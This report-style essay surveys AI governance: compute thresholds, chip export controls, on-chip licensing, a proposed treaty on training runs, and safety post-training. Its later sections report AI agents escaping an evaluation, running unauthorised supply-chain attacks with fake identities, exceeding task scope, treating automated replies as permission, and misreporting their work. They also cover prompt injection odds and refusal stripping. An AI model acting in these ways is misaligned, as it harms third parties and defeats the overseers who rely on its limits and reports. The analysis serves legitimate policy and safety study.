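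The faster rate cannot have held for long across general capabilities. GPT-4 appeared in March 2023 and took over 10²⁵ FLOP to train. If the compute needed to match it had fallen 60-fold every year since, a single H100 could now train an equally good model from scratch in hours for less than $100, which nobody can do. A 3-fold annual fall would put the requirement at a few times 10²³ FLOP, which is much more plausible. The higher estimate may still describe a short burst of progress or improvement at a particular skill, but it is a poor basis for a three-year forecast.

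Even the slower rate is a serious problem for a law with a fixed compute threshold. In his paper on hardware, Ansari reports that the compute used in the largest training runs has been doubling about every six months, which would multiply it by 64 in three years. As a result, each year a fixed threshold covers more models that are no longer near the frontier, while capabilities that once required a run above the threshold become available below it.

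### Capability added after training

Developers can also raise capability after training. The simplest form of inference scaling is to let a model attempt a problem many times and keep the best answer. Suppose that someone has Apertus write a thousand answers of a thousand tokens each. At two operations per weight per token, this takes

2 × (70 × 10⁹) × 10⁶ = 1.4 × 10¹⁷ FLOP,

or about one fifty-millionth of the compute used to train it. If there is a reliable way to recognise a correct answer, as there is for many programming problems, the thousand attempts can solve problems that a single attempt usually would not. The training total stays the same throughout.

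Ansari gives an illustrative example of a capability that might need 10²⁶ FLOP of training if the model answers in one pass, but only 10²⁴ if it can sample repeatedly or reason at length. The first model would be above every threshold in the table and the second below all of them. Ansari also cites Pistillo and Villalobos, who identify three ways around a threshold that involve training: fine-tuning a smaller existing model, reusing parts of other models, and expanding a model that someone has already trained.

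How much inference weakens training-compute thresholds depends on how much compute the extra capability takes. Anyone with a few chips can run a thousand attempts at a task if each uses little compute, but billions of attempts require a large data centre, which is easier to monitor. In either case, training compute is a poor measure of the capability reached, so a regulator would have to look at how people run the model.

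Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, feared that laws tied to training scale would become less effective just as companies turned to reasoning models. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) likewise finds that reinforcement learning and inference compute have become more important relative to pretraining, although pretraining still matters. Caputo relied partly on reports from late 2024 that larger pretraining runs had disappointed their developers, and rapid progress since then makes those reports a weak basis for judging models today. His legal point has held up better. He expected the European threshold to matter more in practice than its wording suggests, even though it creates only a presumption, because it gives a small office a clear rule for deciding whom to regulate.

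### Changing the number

One reply to these objections is to update the compute threshold. Article 51 already requires the Commission to amend it when technical progress makes that necessary, but Ansari notes that the Act has no formula for doing so automatically.

People who want the threshold updated disagree about whether to raise or lower it. Ansari cites a proposal by Erben and colleagues to raise the European threshold to 10²⁶ FLOP and review it periodically. Barnett, who is concerned with bans on training, says a threshold must come down if developers learn to build dangerous models below it. A regulator that wants to examine the most advanced models of the day should raise the threshold as training runs grow, but one worried about a fixed level of capability has to lower it as developers learn to reach that level with less compute.

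The EU defines its upper tier by reference to the most advanced models, which supports raising the threshold. The Commission could then cover older dangerous abilities only by designating individual models. Lowering the threshold would instead burden more developers each year. If 10²⁵ FLOP were the right threshold for a fixed danger today, three years of 3-fold annual progress would lower it to about 4 × 10²³. A run of that size costs around $1.2 million at the prices used above, which many companies and some universities that currently have little to report could afford.

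Counting all the compute that goes into a model is a simpler fix. It accounts for developers shifting work from pretraining to reinforcement learning, and both the EU and California already do it. It works less well when several organisations share the work. For example, the total for Apertus excludes the compute that trained the Llama and Qwen models whose answers it learned from. Adding all of that compute would be unreasonable, since the same model may have supplied examples to hundreds of others. A total based on training runs also leaves out what users do at inference.

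### Testing the model or regulating the company

Rivera would replace compute thresholds with capability thresholds. The government would list dangerous abilities, such as designing new viruses that can replicate, and a model with any of them would face further review. Capability thresholds are closer to the harm that regulators care about, and they could catch models the size of RFdiffusion. However, these abilities are difficult to measure. Language models have many tests, including trials of whether people perform dangerous tasks better with a model's help, but Rivera finds relatively few tests for biological tools. The usual scores for those tools compare a model's rankings with laboratory results, and it is hard to estimate risk from them.

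Testing such tools can itself be dangerous, because someone might have to make a deadlier virus to find out whether its design works. Halstead therefore proposes that governments begin by reviewing published research for signs of dangerous abilities, which needs no new experiments. Such a review is safe and cheap, but it usually happens too late to keep a tool private, because most developers in this field release their models openly. It could still influence what funders and regulators do about the next tool.

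For general-purpose models, *Frontier AI Auditing* defines the frontier by performance, as the models and systems no more than a year behind the best on a broad set of benchmarks. This standard rises as the technology improves, and it includes capability gained from tools or inference. But a developer cannot be sure before training whether its model will qualify, and it might have an incentive to make the model do badly on the chosen tests. Regulators could still use compute as an early warning and use test results to decide borderline cases.

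The remaining option is to regulate the company instead of the model. A developer would owe duties for everything it builds and runs, including unreleased models, small models with dangerous capabilities and the software around them. It could not avoid these duties by splitting a training run or moving compute from training to inference. Large companies are also easier to find than models, and they can pay for safety staff more easily than small companies can.

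The American laws apply the revenue test in addition to the compute line, so the test can only reduce the number of developers with the heaviest duties. A company with $10 billion in revenue and a dangerous model trained on 10²⁴ FLOP has no duties under SB 53 if it has never trained a larger one. Revenue is a reasonable guide to which companies can afford the duties, but a poor guide to which can build something dangerous. For example, a new company with plenty of investment but no sales could spend $330 million on a run of 10²⁶ FLOP and still avoid writing a safety framework in California.

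A size test would miss many developers of biological tools, because they are university groups with little or no revenue. Rivera suggests using research grants instead. Before funding a project that is likely to produce a model with a listed dangerous ability, an American agency would require a review of its risks and benefits and a plan to manage them, and the developers would test the model before releasing it. This would cover even a laboratory that trains a model for a few hundred dollars, but only if it seeks federal funding.

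## Withholding and monitoring AI chips

Preventing a large training run, rather than just imposing duties on the developer, requires control over the chips. A government can block their sale, a cloud provider can turn away a customer, and engineers could build chips that stop working without a valid licence. Measures that only monitor chips also matter, because a state cannot enforce a limit on training runs it cannot detect.

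Ansari sorted 20 such measures into four groups by how close they were to working in April 2026. The first group was already deployable. The second, near-term measures, needed engineering but no basic research. The third needed research and development (R&D) because nobody had a working prototype, and the fourth was speculative. The table gives his ratings for the main measures.

| Measure | Who acts | What they observe | What it stops | Ansari's rating |
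|---|---|---|---|---|
| Export controls | Governments | Type of chip, destination, declared buyer | A sale or shipment | Deployable now |
| On-site inspection | Inspectors | The machines and what they are running | Nothing directly | Deployable now |
| Identity checks in the cloud | Cloud providers | Who the customer is and who owns it | Rental to a barred customer | Near-term |
| Chip registry | A state or treaty body | Who holds each chip from factory to scrap | Nothing directly, though it shows which chips are missing | Near-term |
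| Location check | Chip maker or government | Roughly where each chip is | Nothing directly | Near-term in software |
| Meter or licence inside the chip | Chip maker and a licensing authority | Operations performed | Work beyond the licensed amount | Needs R&D |
| Built-in limits on links between chips | Chip maker | Which chips exchange data | Assembly of a large cluster | Speculative |
| Joint approval of training runs | Several governments, each with a key | Requests to start a run | A large run that lacks a signature | Speculative |

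Most of the measures that could be deployed now monitor chips from the outside or depend on a company's cooperation. A treaty between rivals would benefit most from mechanisms inside the chip that measure and restrict its use, but those are years away.

### Export controls and rented chips

The United States has restricted exports of advanced chips to China since October 2022. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes a long, uneven tightening of the controls since then. An exporter needs a licence for a listed chip, so officials can stop the shipment. Ansari notes that after the sale, the controls themselves give officials no way to check where a chip went or who is using it.

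The controls also allow a large trade in less advanced chips. In late 2026 the US government considered sales of Nvidia's H200 chip to China case by case but did not consider sales of Blackwell, the next generation. Nvidia said it had stopped selling H200s there, yet it earned $2.4 billion in the region from less advanced chips in the three months to October, according to Eastland in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*.

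Until November 2026, a Chinese company that could not buy Blackwell chips could rent time on them in a Southeast Asian data centre (The Tech Portal, *After Nvidia turmoil, US starts policing who can log in*, 2026). The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs American export controls, had advised that renting out computing capacity was not an export, since the provider ships nothing to the user. A new rule, in force since 19 November, is meant to stop companies from using rented chips to get around the limits on shipments, according to BIS (2026).

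Under this rule, anyone who exports or transfers covered chips needs a licence if they know that a data centre will use them to give certain companies computing power above 12 million units of "total processing performance", a measure of chip speed. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) cites a conversion of this limit to about 750 Nvidia H100s. The companies are those with headquarters, or an ultimate parent, in China or another country under an American arms embargo.

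750 H100s would perform about 2.2 × 10²² operations a day at the speed Maiwald and colleagues assumed. They would reach 10²⁴ FLOP in 46 days, the European threshold of 10²⁵ in about 15 months, and 10²⁶ in nearly 13 years. A customer just under the limit could fine-tune models and train modest ones, but would have far too little computing power to train a frontier model.

The limit applies to one data centre, or to several that share work over a network. A company could try to rent 700 chips in each of ten separate centres. The rule might cover this if spreading a training run across the centres makes them "linked".

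The rule still applies to chips after delivery. If a foreign data centre takes on a restricted customer, chips it installed years ago can require a new authorisation, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). Shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil now need licences too, unless they are for American-owned companies, in which case the exporter must report them monthly. The rule also repealed an export control on the weights of certain AI models, which was part of a 2025 framework that the government had never enforced.

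The rule's legal basis is uncertain. The law firm WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that BIS had campaigned for a bill to give it power over remote access, apparently because it believed it lacked that power. Nvidia, which had lobbied against the rule, now says it would support such a law.

### What a cloud provider can observe

The new rule works only if data centres know their customers. Exporters must keep records of how a foreign data centre checks who owns and controls the companies it serves. If the centre will not answer, the exporter must treat this as a warning sign and resolve it before shipping. Identity checks on this scale were still a near-term measure in Ansari's ratings.

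Customers can hide a training run in ways other than giving a false name. Ansari cites software that used records of power draw and network traffic to recognise AI training with 95% accuracy across ten model designs. The customers in that test had no reason to disguise their work, and nobody has systematically measured how well the method works against customers who try to.

A customer can also split a run among providers, much as money launderers split deposits to stay below a bank's reporting limit. One analysis that Ansari cites shows that the developer of BLOOM, a language model trained with 5.8 × 10²³ FLOP, could in theory have presented the work as 58 separate jobs of 10²² FLOP. Providers would have to share information about their customers to detect this. One proposal limits the intrusion by having each provider count a customer's chip-hours and raise a warning at set fractions of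 a legal threshold, without looking at code or data.

### Smuggling and location checks

American prosecutors have brought several large smuggling cases. In 2026 they charged three people with conspiring to smuggle AI chips worth billions of dollars to China, and in November 2025 they indicted three Chinese nationals over shipments through countries such as Thailand and Malaysia, according to Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling*. These accusations do not establish how many chips reached China. The Singapore company Megaspeed, which bought more than $4.8 billion of Nvidia chips over two years, is under criminal investigation and denies diverting any to China. The allegations against Megaspeed drove much of the push in Congress for tighter controls, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026).

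Nvidia has called the known diversion insignificant compared with the capacity China already has, according to Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear* (2026). Ansari also cites assessments that diversion is relatively small. But even a small share of a country's chips may be enough for one dangerous training run. At a 2025 price of about $31,000 each, a billion dollars buys about 32,000 H100s, which could complete a run of 10²⁶ FLOP in three and a half months.

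To check a chip's location, a trusted server at a known place sends it a cryptographic challenge and times the reply. No signal travels faster than light, which covers 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so a round trip of four milliseconds means the chip is at most 600 kilometres away. A smuggler can delay the reply to make a chip appear farther from the server but cannot make it appear closer. Using several servers narrows down the area. Ansari cites an estimate that a few dozen servers would be enough and would cost under $1 million over several years.

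The industry's position on tracking has shifted. In March 2026 a trade association that includes Nvidia called the requirements untested and potentially unworkable. Congressman Bill Foster, a sponsor of the bill, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately, but never in writing, that the company could meet the requirements. On 30 November, Nvidia announced that some overseas cloud providers would have to use its Fleet Intelligence software, which verifies chips and their locations for government audits. The software covers more than 100,000 processors, according to CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers*. This supports Ansari's near-term rating, at least for customers that Nvidia can bind by contract, a group that excludes buyers of smuggled chips.

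Foster's bill, the Chip Security Act, would make chip tracking mandatory. The May 2025 version gave the Commerce Department 180 days to require location verification on exported chips, according to TechRadar's *Congress wants geotracking tech in high-end GPUs*. Infobae reports that under the looser later text, companies could comply through site inspections, sworn statements or signals from the chip, the last being the hardest to evade. Chip makers would also have to tell the government if they suspected that chips had reached prohibited users, according to The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips*.

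In early December 2026, congressional leaders agreed to attach the Chip Security Act and two other bills to the annual defence bill. The AI Overwatch Act would bar sales of Blackwell-level chips to China for at least 18 months, and the Match Act would press allied countries to restrict sales of chipmaking machines. Eastland reports that the defence bill still had to pass, but that it has done so every year for half a century.

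The bill's tracking requirement would let officials find a diverted chip but not switch it off. Foster plans a stricter bill for 2027 that would require each advanced processor to verify a licence before connecting.

### Meters and locks inside the chip

Nvidia's H100 chip already has counters for operations, memory use and power. Regulators could read them at little extra cost, but Nvidia built them for debugging, and whoever controls the chip's firmware (its built-in software) can tamper with them.

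Engineers have proposed two sturdier designs. One puts a separate processor in a sealed enclosure with the AI chip to inspect all data going in and out. If someone opens the enclosure, the processor erases its secret keys or blows fuses that permanently disable the chip. The other design spreads thousands of small security blocks across the chip. Each block permits a limited amount of work. If that allowance runs out and no new licence arrives, the block corrupts the circuit it guards. Ten thousand such blocks would use less than 1% of an H100's transistors. Ansari suspects that each block is too small to hold adequate defences against an attacker who infers its keys from its power use.

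A milder scheme would slow a chip to 1% of its speed when its licence expires. Intel already sells processors with features that customers pay to unlock, so the commercial idea is not new. Securing the chip is much harder, because the attacker owns it and can take it apart.

The security a chip needs depends on the attacker. A company avoiding paperwork would probably tamper with software, which existing protections can largely prevent. A well-funded criminal group might extract keys with commercial laboratory equipment. A state could rewire individual chips under a microscope, but this would be far too slow for thousands of chips, so it would do better to plant a flaw during design or manufacturing. Ansari therefore thinks that chips that show signs of tampering matter more for a treaty than unbreakable ones, which means that inspectors must be able to examine the chips.

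He cites an estimate that the new hardware would take 18 months to four years to develop, and another four years to reach enough chips. If chip makers started now, it would reach enough chips between 2032 and 2034.

### A treaty against large training runs

The most ambitious use of chip controls is an outright ban. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) describes how one could work. The ban is meant to prevent superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than people at every mental task, until somebody knows how to build it safely, which might take decades. The proposal comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Barnett, one of the co-authors, works.

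The agreement would forbid any training run above 10²⁴ FLOP. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would need approval and monitoring, and smaller ones would need neither. The largest protein model in Maiwald and colleagues' filtering experiments would be small enough to need neither. O'Brien and colleagues would have needed approval for each of their language models, which took about 2.3 × 10²² FLOP to train. Apertus would be illegal because its training run used almost seven times the limit.

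To enforce this, states would first have to find existing chips, using sales records, electricity use, intelligence agencies and whistleblowers. Nobody would be allowed to keep more than the equivalent of 16 H100s outside a monitored data centre. Sixteen H100s cost about half a million dollars in 2025. Under the same assumptions as before, they would take about three weeks to perform 10²² operations and six years to perform 10²⁴, so nobody could easily break the main prohibition with a single unmonitored cluster.

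States would also track newly made chips from the factory and send them only to monitored centres. This is the easier half of the job because few factories make them. Inspectors would at first have continuous physical access to the centres to make sure the chips were running existing models and not training forbidden ones. Better on-chip monitors could later replace some inspections and allow a wider range of work.

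A fixed limit would become less effective as researchers learned to do more with less compute, so the agreement would also restrict research. Barnett expects any restraint lasting more than a few months to need some limits on work that makes AI more capable in general or makes training easier to spread across many sites. Governments would interview researchers regularly and protect whistleblowers. The research limits may be the hardest part to enforce because ideas can't be detected through electricity use, though only a fairly small number of people can currently advance frontier AI.

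*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes a similar plan for a "pause button". To keep the limit up to date, officials would run broad capability tests on new models and lower the limit whenever a model reached a given score with less compute than before.

The United States and China would lead the agreement through a council that other states could join. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. They acknowledge that the political will for an agreement does not exist.

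### How states could lose the option

Barnett asks whether governments could still impose such a regime if they decided in a few years that they needed one. He sorts the ways they could lose this option into four groups: chips that nobody can track or monitor, training methods that defeat the compute limit, dangerous models that already exist, and political obstacles.

Untracked chips come from governments as well as from smuggling. A state that expects a ban has reason to stockpile chips beforehand, or to keep them in military sites that it will not open to a rival. Chinese AI companies reportedly did something similar on a small scale in November 2026, when they tried to reserve capacity in overseas data centres before the American rule arrived.

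Of the training methods, distributed training most directly threatens a limit on cluster size. Normally the processors in a training run exchange results after every step, which requires very fast connections and therefore a single site. In low-communication training, each site works on its own copy of the model for many steps before merging its changes with the others'. The sites that trained INTELLECT-1, for example, synchronised every 38 minutes. Ansari reports that start-ups have trained models with up to 10 billion weights this way, across continents and over ordinary internet connections.

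Suppose a company buys 22 clusters of 16 H100s, each small enough to escape monitoring under the treaty, and puts each in a separate rented office. The chips cost about $11 million. If spreading the work out did not slow it down, a training run would pass the treaty's limit of 10²⁴ FLOP in around 100 days. Some slowdown is likely, but the company could make up for it with a few more offices. It is unclear whether distributed training can keep up with the largest data centres, but it would not have to do so to break this treaty, because the limit is well below the compute used to train frontier models.

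Barnett suggests capping the memory of unmonitored clusters, making the permitted clusters smaller, or asking internet providers to look for the traffic between sites. Each option has drawbacks. For example, smaller permitted clusters would require inspecting many more laboratories and businesses, and a careful group could disguise its traffic. The treaty's ban on research into distributed training is meant to avoid this problem, but companies and universities continue to publish such research.

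The third group, dangerous models that already exist, would force governments to supervise the running of models as well as their training. A model that could do AI research by itself would especially damage the regime, because interviews with human scientists would no longer reveal who was improving the technology.

Political obstacles include public dependence on AI, lobbying by AI companies, rivals' refusal to admit inspectors, weak deterrence and a more divided world. Barnett considers company influence reversible, and Nvidia is a recent American example. In 2025 it led a successful effort to remove an earlier chip measure from the defence bill. A year later, under pressure over Megaspeed, it said it was open to supporting the kind of limits it had long resisted. Barnett considers algorithmic progress and the creation of a dangerous model almost impossible to reverse.

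### Objections and replies

Critics say that compute limits stop good projects along with bad ones. The treaty, for example, would have outlawed a model that a Swiss canton uses to translate documents. The best reply is that nobody can reliably predict a large model's abilities, so a rule that banned only the dangerous training runs would fail when it mattered. People would also keep the AI they already have. This argument is persuasive if the chance of extinction is anywhere near the 10% that Scher and colleagues treat as a common expert view. The same ban would be far out of proportion as a response to fraud or ordinary cybercrime.

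Export controls are imprecise in a different way, because they restrict users mainly by nationality. The November rule exempts computing used only for commercial recommender systems, such as those that suggest products to shoppers, which is a step towards regulating by use. But a company has to file for the exemption, and someone has to be able to check its claim.

The objection about power is harder to answer. An oppressive government could use a register of every advanced chip to find out who could train a model without its approval. Remote locks would let whoever held the keys disable another country's data centres. Because chip design and production are so concentrated, Ansari expects chip-importing states to resist giving the United States and a few others such leverage. The International Atomic Energy Agency, the usual model for these proposals, inspects nuclear plants with their governments'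 consent and cannot shut them down remotely.

Large companies could also gain. Barnett would discourage direct sales to small buyers and have them rent computing power from cloud companies, since chips in a few big data centres are easier to find. A university that now owns its chips would depend on a cloud company, which might also sell AI models that compete with the university's own. Established developers could also lobby for licence conditions that only they could afford to meet.

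Defenders reply that an unrestrained race also concentrates power, perhaps permanently, in whichever company or state first builds a superintelligence. Scher and colleagues concede that their agreement opens some paths to authoritarian rule, but they think the danger is smaller than on the present course. Engineers could also divide control of the keys so that disabling chips required the consent of most participating governments, but nobody has built such a system or settled what would happen if a signatory failed to answer. The treaty would start with a council of two, because fewer members can change the rules faster to keep up with the technology. Every other country would then be subject to rules that Washington and Beijing could rewrite. The objection is therefore strongest against remote locks and the two-member council, and much weaker against counting chips or carrying out inspections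 with the owner's consent.

Sceptics of verification argue that neither superpower would let the other's inspectors into its military data centres, and that a treaty without inspections would restrain only the honest side. Barnett points to the START treaties, under which the United States and the Soviet Union accepted invasive monitoring of nuclear sites despite deep distrust. Physical inspection needs no new technology. If states do not trust the chip monitors, they can disconnect their chips and let inspectors confirm that the power is off, though this stops all the work those chips were doing. Verification is therefore possible today, but governments would probably accept that loss only if they were already very frightened.

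Finally, compute limits do little about models that already exist, since running a single copy takes few chips. The treaty would let people keep using existing models because its designers judged that none of them was catastrophically dangerous. If a catastrophically dangerous model appeared before the treaty took effect, states would also have to monitor the small clusters that the treaty leaves alone, which Barnett thinks may be prohibitively difficult.

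## Training the model itself to behave safely

Chip controls do little about a model that already exists, but its developer can still change how it behaves by training it further. The constraint is then stored in the model's weights, so it works wherever the model runs, without a separate filter, until somebody retrains the model. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document for the flagship model it released in September, describes this training as the company's primary defence against unwanted behaviour by its models, with monitoring as an additional layer.

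### Demonstrations, preferences and principles

The simplest method is to train the model on demonstrations, which are good answers to a set of requests, written by people or by another model. This makes the model more likely to produce similar answers. A developer who wants a model to decline requests for malware includes examples of such refusals in the training data. Demonstrations give the model little information about how bad other answers would be, and nobody can write one for every situation.

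Preference training uses comparisons instead. Labellers see two answers to the same request and choose the better one. A second model, called a reward model, learns to give each answer a score r that predicts these choices:

P(labeller prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)).

If A scores two points more than B, the predicted chance that a labeller prefers A is 88%. The developer then trains the main model to maximise

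average score − β × D,

where D measures how far the model's answers have moved from those it gave before this stage, and β sets the penalty for moving. Without the penalty, the model would tend to drift towards strange answers that the reward model overrates. Preference training teaches whatever the labellers reward, including their mistakes. If they like confident reports and cannot check the work, the model may learn to claim success when it has failed.

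A developer can also train a model against written principles, as the Apertus team did when it had another model grade answers against the Swiss charter. OpenAI's equivalent is the Model Spec, a public document on how its models should behave. OpenAI taught Astra the spec with many varied examples of the principles being applied, and with exercises in problems such as what common sense requires of an agent. Astra writes out its intermediate reasoning, called a chain of thought, before it answers, so it can work through a principle before acting. People can debate and amend a written principle more easily than a million separate judgements by labellers. But an amendment doesn't change the weights until the developer retrains the model, and a model can learn to satisfy the grader without following the principle.

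Refusal training applies these methods to requests that the model should decline. If the examples contain only dangerous requests, the model may learn to refuse everything on those subjects, so developers add harmless requests that look similar. OpenAI tests whether the response itself breaks the company's policies, so a model can pass by giving only the harmless part of an answer.

Unlearning targets a model's capabilities rather than its propensities. The developer trains a finished model to do worse on chosen text, for example by pushing its predictions away from that text, and uses other training to preserve the rest of its skills. If it worked completely, unlearning would give the same result as filtering without the need to repeat pretraining. In the filtering experiments, however, unlearned knowledge came back with far less fine-tuning than knowledge filtered out of the training data.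 This is probably because the training stops once the model fails a test of virology, for example, and a model can fail in many ways while keeping most of its knowledge of the subject.

### Why a refusal leaves the capability in place

Suppose a model answers a certain dangerous question 95% of the time, and refusal training makes it decline 95% of the time instead. Once a refusal is likely, further changes to the weights add almost no reward. Erasing the knowledge would reduce the reward, because the model needs the same knowledge to answer permitted questions. For example, a model that explains how a vaccine works has to represent how the virus enters a cell. The penalty on D also discourages large changes, so training tends to produce a small change that connects a type of request to a refusal.

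Jailbreaks support this account, because a model that refuses a question in one wording may answer it correctly in another, which it could not do without the knowledge. Tampering supports it too, because an amount of fine-tuning far too small to teach a subject can bring the answers back.

A RAND team under the molecular biologist Steph Guerra evaluated several open-weight models for biosecurity risk. The models were about as capable as frontier models, and Guerra calls removing their safeguards "pretty trivial and low-cost". She thinks many capable actors could obtain such a model and strip out its refusals. This is good evidence that refusals do not stop a competent person who has the weights, but it does not establish how much the model would help them. Guerra describes information from a model as one small step towards an attack, with the practical obstacles still to come. The result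 also does not apply directly to closed models, whose customers cannot access the weights, although she warns that those are not tamper-free either. She would like tamper-resistant safeguards but is unsure whether anyone will ever achieve them.

Few developers of open models evaluate them with these risks in mind. *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches* (Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 37 families of open-weight models from 2025 and early 2026 against four standards designed for models that anyone can alter. One family met all four, and most met none.

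### Context and useful knowledge

Supporters of this placement can point out that a trained model can take the whole conversation into account when it answers, whereas a data filter or an export licence applies before anyone makes a request. OpenAI tested Astra on conversations about self-harm and violence in which no single message reveals a harmful intention, and reports significant gains over earlier models. It also trained Astra to refuse more requests from users the company has flagged as high-risk, and to apply stricter limits when a user seems to be under 18.

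The model only has the context it receives, though, and an attacker supplies much of that. The criminal who wants a phishing email need not mention the attachment. Agents are also exposed to prompt injection, in which a web page or email contains instructions meant to redirect the agent. In OpenAI's internal tests, resistance to these attacks rose from 96.23% to 99.79% with Astra. The remaining 0.21% matters little for one careless click and a great deal against someone who keeps trying. If each attempt were independent, the chance that at least one of a thousand attempts succeeded would be

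1 − 0.9979¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 88%.

Real attempts are not independent, since an attacker may repeat a method that never works or learn from one that nearly worked. The testing company Gray Swan measured repeated attempts directly, using a curated set of 1,810 attacks. It estimated that an attacker with 15 attempts would succeed at least once in 8.5% of scenarios against Astra with safeguards enabled. The figure for Astra's predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, was 27.0%.

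The claim that refusals preserve useful knowledge holds up well for closed models. The developer can let an approved vaccine researcher get an answer that the same model refuses to give an anonymous user. But whoever gets past the refusals also gets the knowledge, and with an open-weight model that could be anyone who downloads it.

Users can also lose access to the knowledge if the model refuses too much. OpenAI reports that Astra handled harmful requests more safely than its predecessors and also refused fewer harmless ones. Improvement on both is encouraging, because a developer could easily improve one by making the other worse. OpenAI selected difficult prompts for the test, so the scores do not measure how often Astra makes either error in everyday use.

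### Revision between versions

Changing a model's refusals takes another round of post-training instead of a new pretraining run, so a developer can correct faults it finds in the current version. But the new version may be worse in other ways. OpenAI found that GPT-5.6 was more likely than GPT-5.5 to go beyond what the user intended.

A similar problem led OpenAI to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October 2026. According to *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026), the model was more deceptive than its predecessor and sometimes misreported what it had done. It also went beyond its authorised task without checking back. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it "didn't quite meet the bar" on either point.

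According to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*, GPT-6.1 Astra had improved at avoiding what OpenAI calls "model laziness", or stopping before a task is complete. Jain finds it hard to balance this persistence with staying inside permitted limits. A missing file and a refused permission can both block a task, and training that rewards finishing can teach an agent to work around both.

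The decision is evidence that tests before release can catch a regression and that a developer will sometimes give up a launch because of one. It doesn't show how GPT-6.1 Astra would have behaved with customers. OpenAI ran the tests, set the standard for release and judged the result itself, so another developer with the same findings might have released the model.

OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, nearly two months later, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026). *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes OpenAI's summary of its tests. According to that summary, the new model did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, which check whether a model acts as its developer intends, but was more likely to leave known obstacles out of its reports. Inaccurate reporting was one of the two faults that had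 stopped the release of GPT-6.1, so revision seems to have reduced that problem without eliminating it. The developer of an open-weight model has less room to revise, because it cannot withdraw the old version after publishing a safer one.

### What the system itself tends to do

The remaining claim is that trained behaviour is the only constraint that addresses a system's own tendencies. OpenAI treats malicious users and unauthorised action by the model as separate routes to severe harm from Astra, and this claim matters most for the second. Locking a folder protects only the files that somebody thought to lock, but an agent trained to check who owns a file could leave the unlocked files alone too.

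OpenAI tested this kind of caution in simulated workplaces with email, web browsing and sales software. GPT-5.6 Sol caused an unwanted outcome, such as an unauthorised purchase or a data leak, in 18.8% of tests, and Astra did so in 3.4%. When OpenAI gave both models written instructions on when to ask the user first, the rates fell to 8.0% and 3.0%. This supports the claim that a new version can have better tendencies, and suggests that deployers of a less well-trained model can get much of the benefit of better training from a prompt.

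Post-training is the most direct way to change a model's propensities, but the pretraining data also affect them. In experiments by Tice and colleagues, adding text about well-behaved AI to the pretraining data improved the models' conduct. OpenAI says that its alignment work on Astra extended from the composition of the pretraining data to grading during reinforcement learning.

### Conflicting tests of GPT-6 Astra

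OpenAI and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) both tested whether Astra stays within its assigned task, and they disagree on whether it does so better than Sol. The table gives the share of runs in which each model went beyond its task. OpenAI's figures are for the models' maximum reasoning effort.

| What the model did | Tester | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tried to get around a second model that had blocked a command | OpenAI | 5% | 0% |
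| Looked for a way past a warning or access error | OpenAI | 64% | 19% |
| Attacked a planted target outside a very hard hacking task | OpenAI | 55.4% | 0% |
| Completed a supply-chain attack on software outside the task | AISI | 6.3% | 29.2% |

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke out of an internal cybersecurity evaluation and into Hugging Face, a site for sharing models. OpenAI then built a test with an assigned problem and planted an easier target in the equipment surrounding the test. Astra never attacked the planted target, and it solved the assigned problem legitimately in 1.3% of runs.

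In AISI's test on a simulated internet, Astra ran supply-chain attacks, which hide harmful code in software that the real target will later install. It created fake identities to deceive software developers, used fake accounts to argue against accurate security reviews, and delivered malicious code to open-source projects, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). AISI then tightened the instructions, restricting the task to a list of local systems, but Astra still occasionally carried out complete attacks on simulated targets that were not on the list.

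Astra often asked for permission before attacking, which the older models never did. It received an automated reply to use its best judgement, and sometimes took this as approval even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated. Asking first is sensible, but it isn't a safeguard if the agent treats any reply as approval. Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns* reports that at other times Astra reasoned that an action was out of scope but went ahead because the action seemed harmless or nobody had explicitly forbidden it.

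Part of the increase from 6.3% to 29.2% may reflect skill, since completing such an attack takes ability as well as willingness, and Astra is better at hacking. Skill probably does not explain the whole increase, because AISI also found more unsanctioned activity in general, including simple steps such as posting from fake accounts. GPT-5.5, an older model, completed no attacks, though AISI gave it a smaller set of tests.

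Training may also have taught Astra to avoid one kind of cheating without teaching it to respect limits in general. OpenAI says it did not train on environments built to imitate the planted target, but its training does penalise cheating and unauthorised actions in other tasks. Attacking test equipment resembles the penalised behaviour more closely than deceiving the maintainers of an open-source project does. OpenAI accepts that a rate of zero with two planted services is limited evidence of how Astra would behave in other tasks.

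AISI ran its simulation with OpenAI's cyber classifiers off, which was the right way to test what the training achieved by itself. The result can't be used to estimate how often a customer's agent would attack somebody, because those classifiers are meant to block this activity and most customers never give an agent such a task. The 29.2% figure is strong evidence that training did not stop Astra from overstepping in at least one demanding setting, but it does not establish that Astra is worse than Sol overall.

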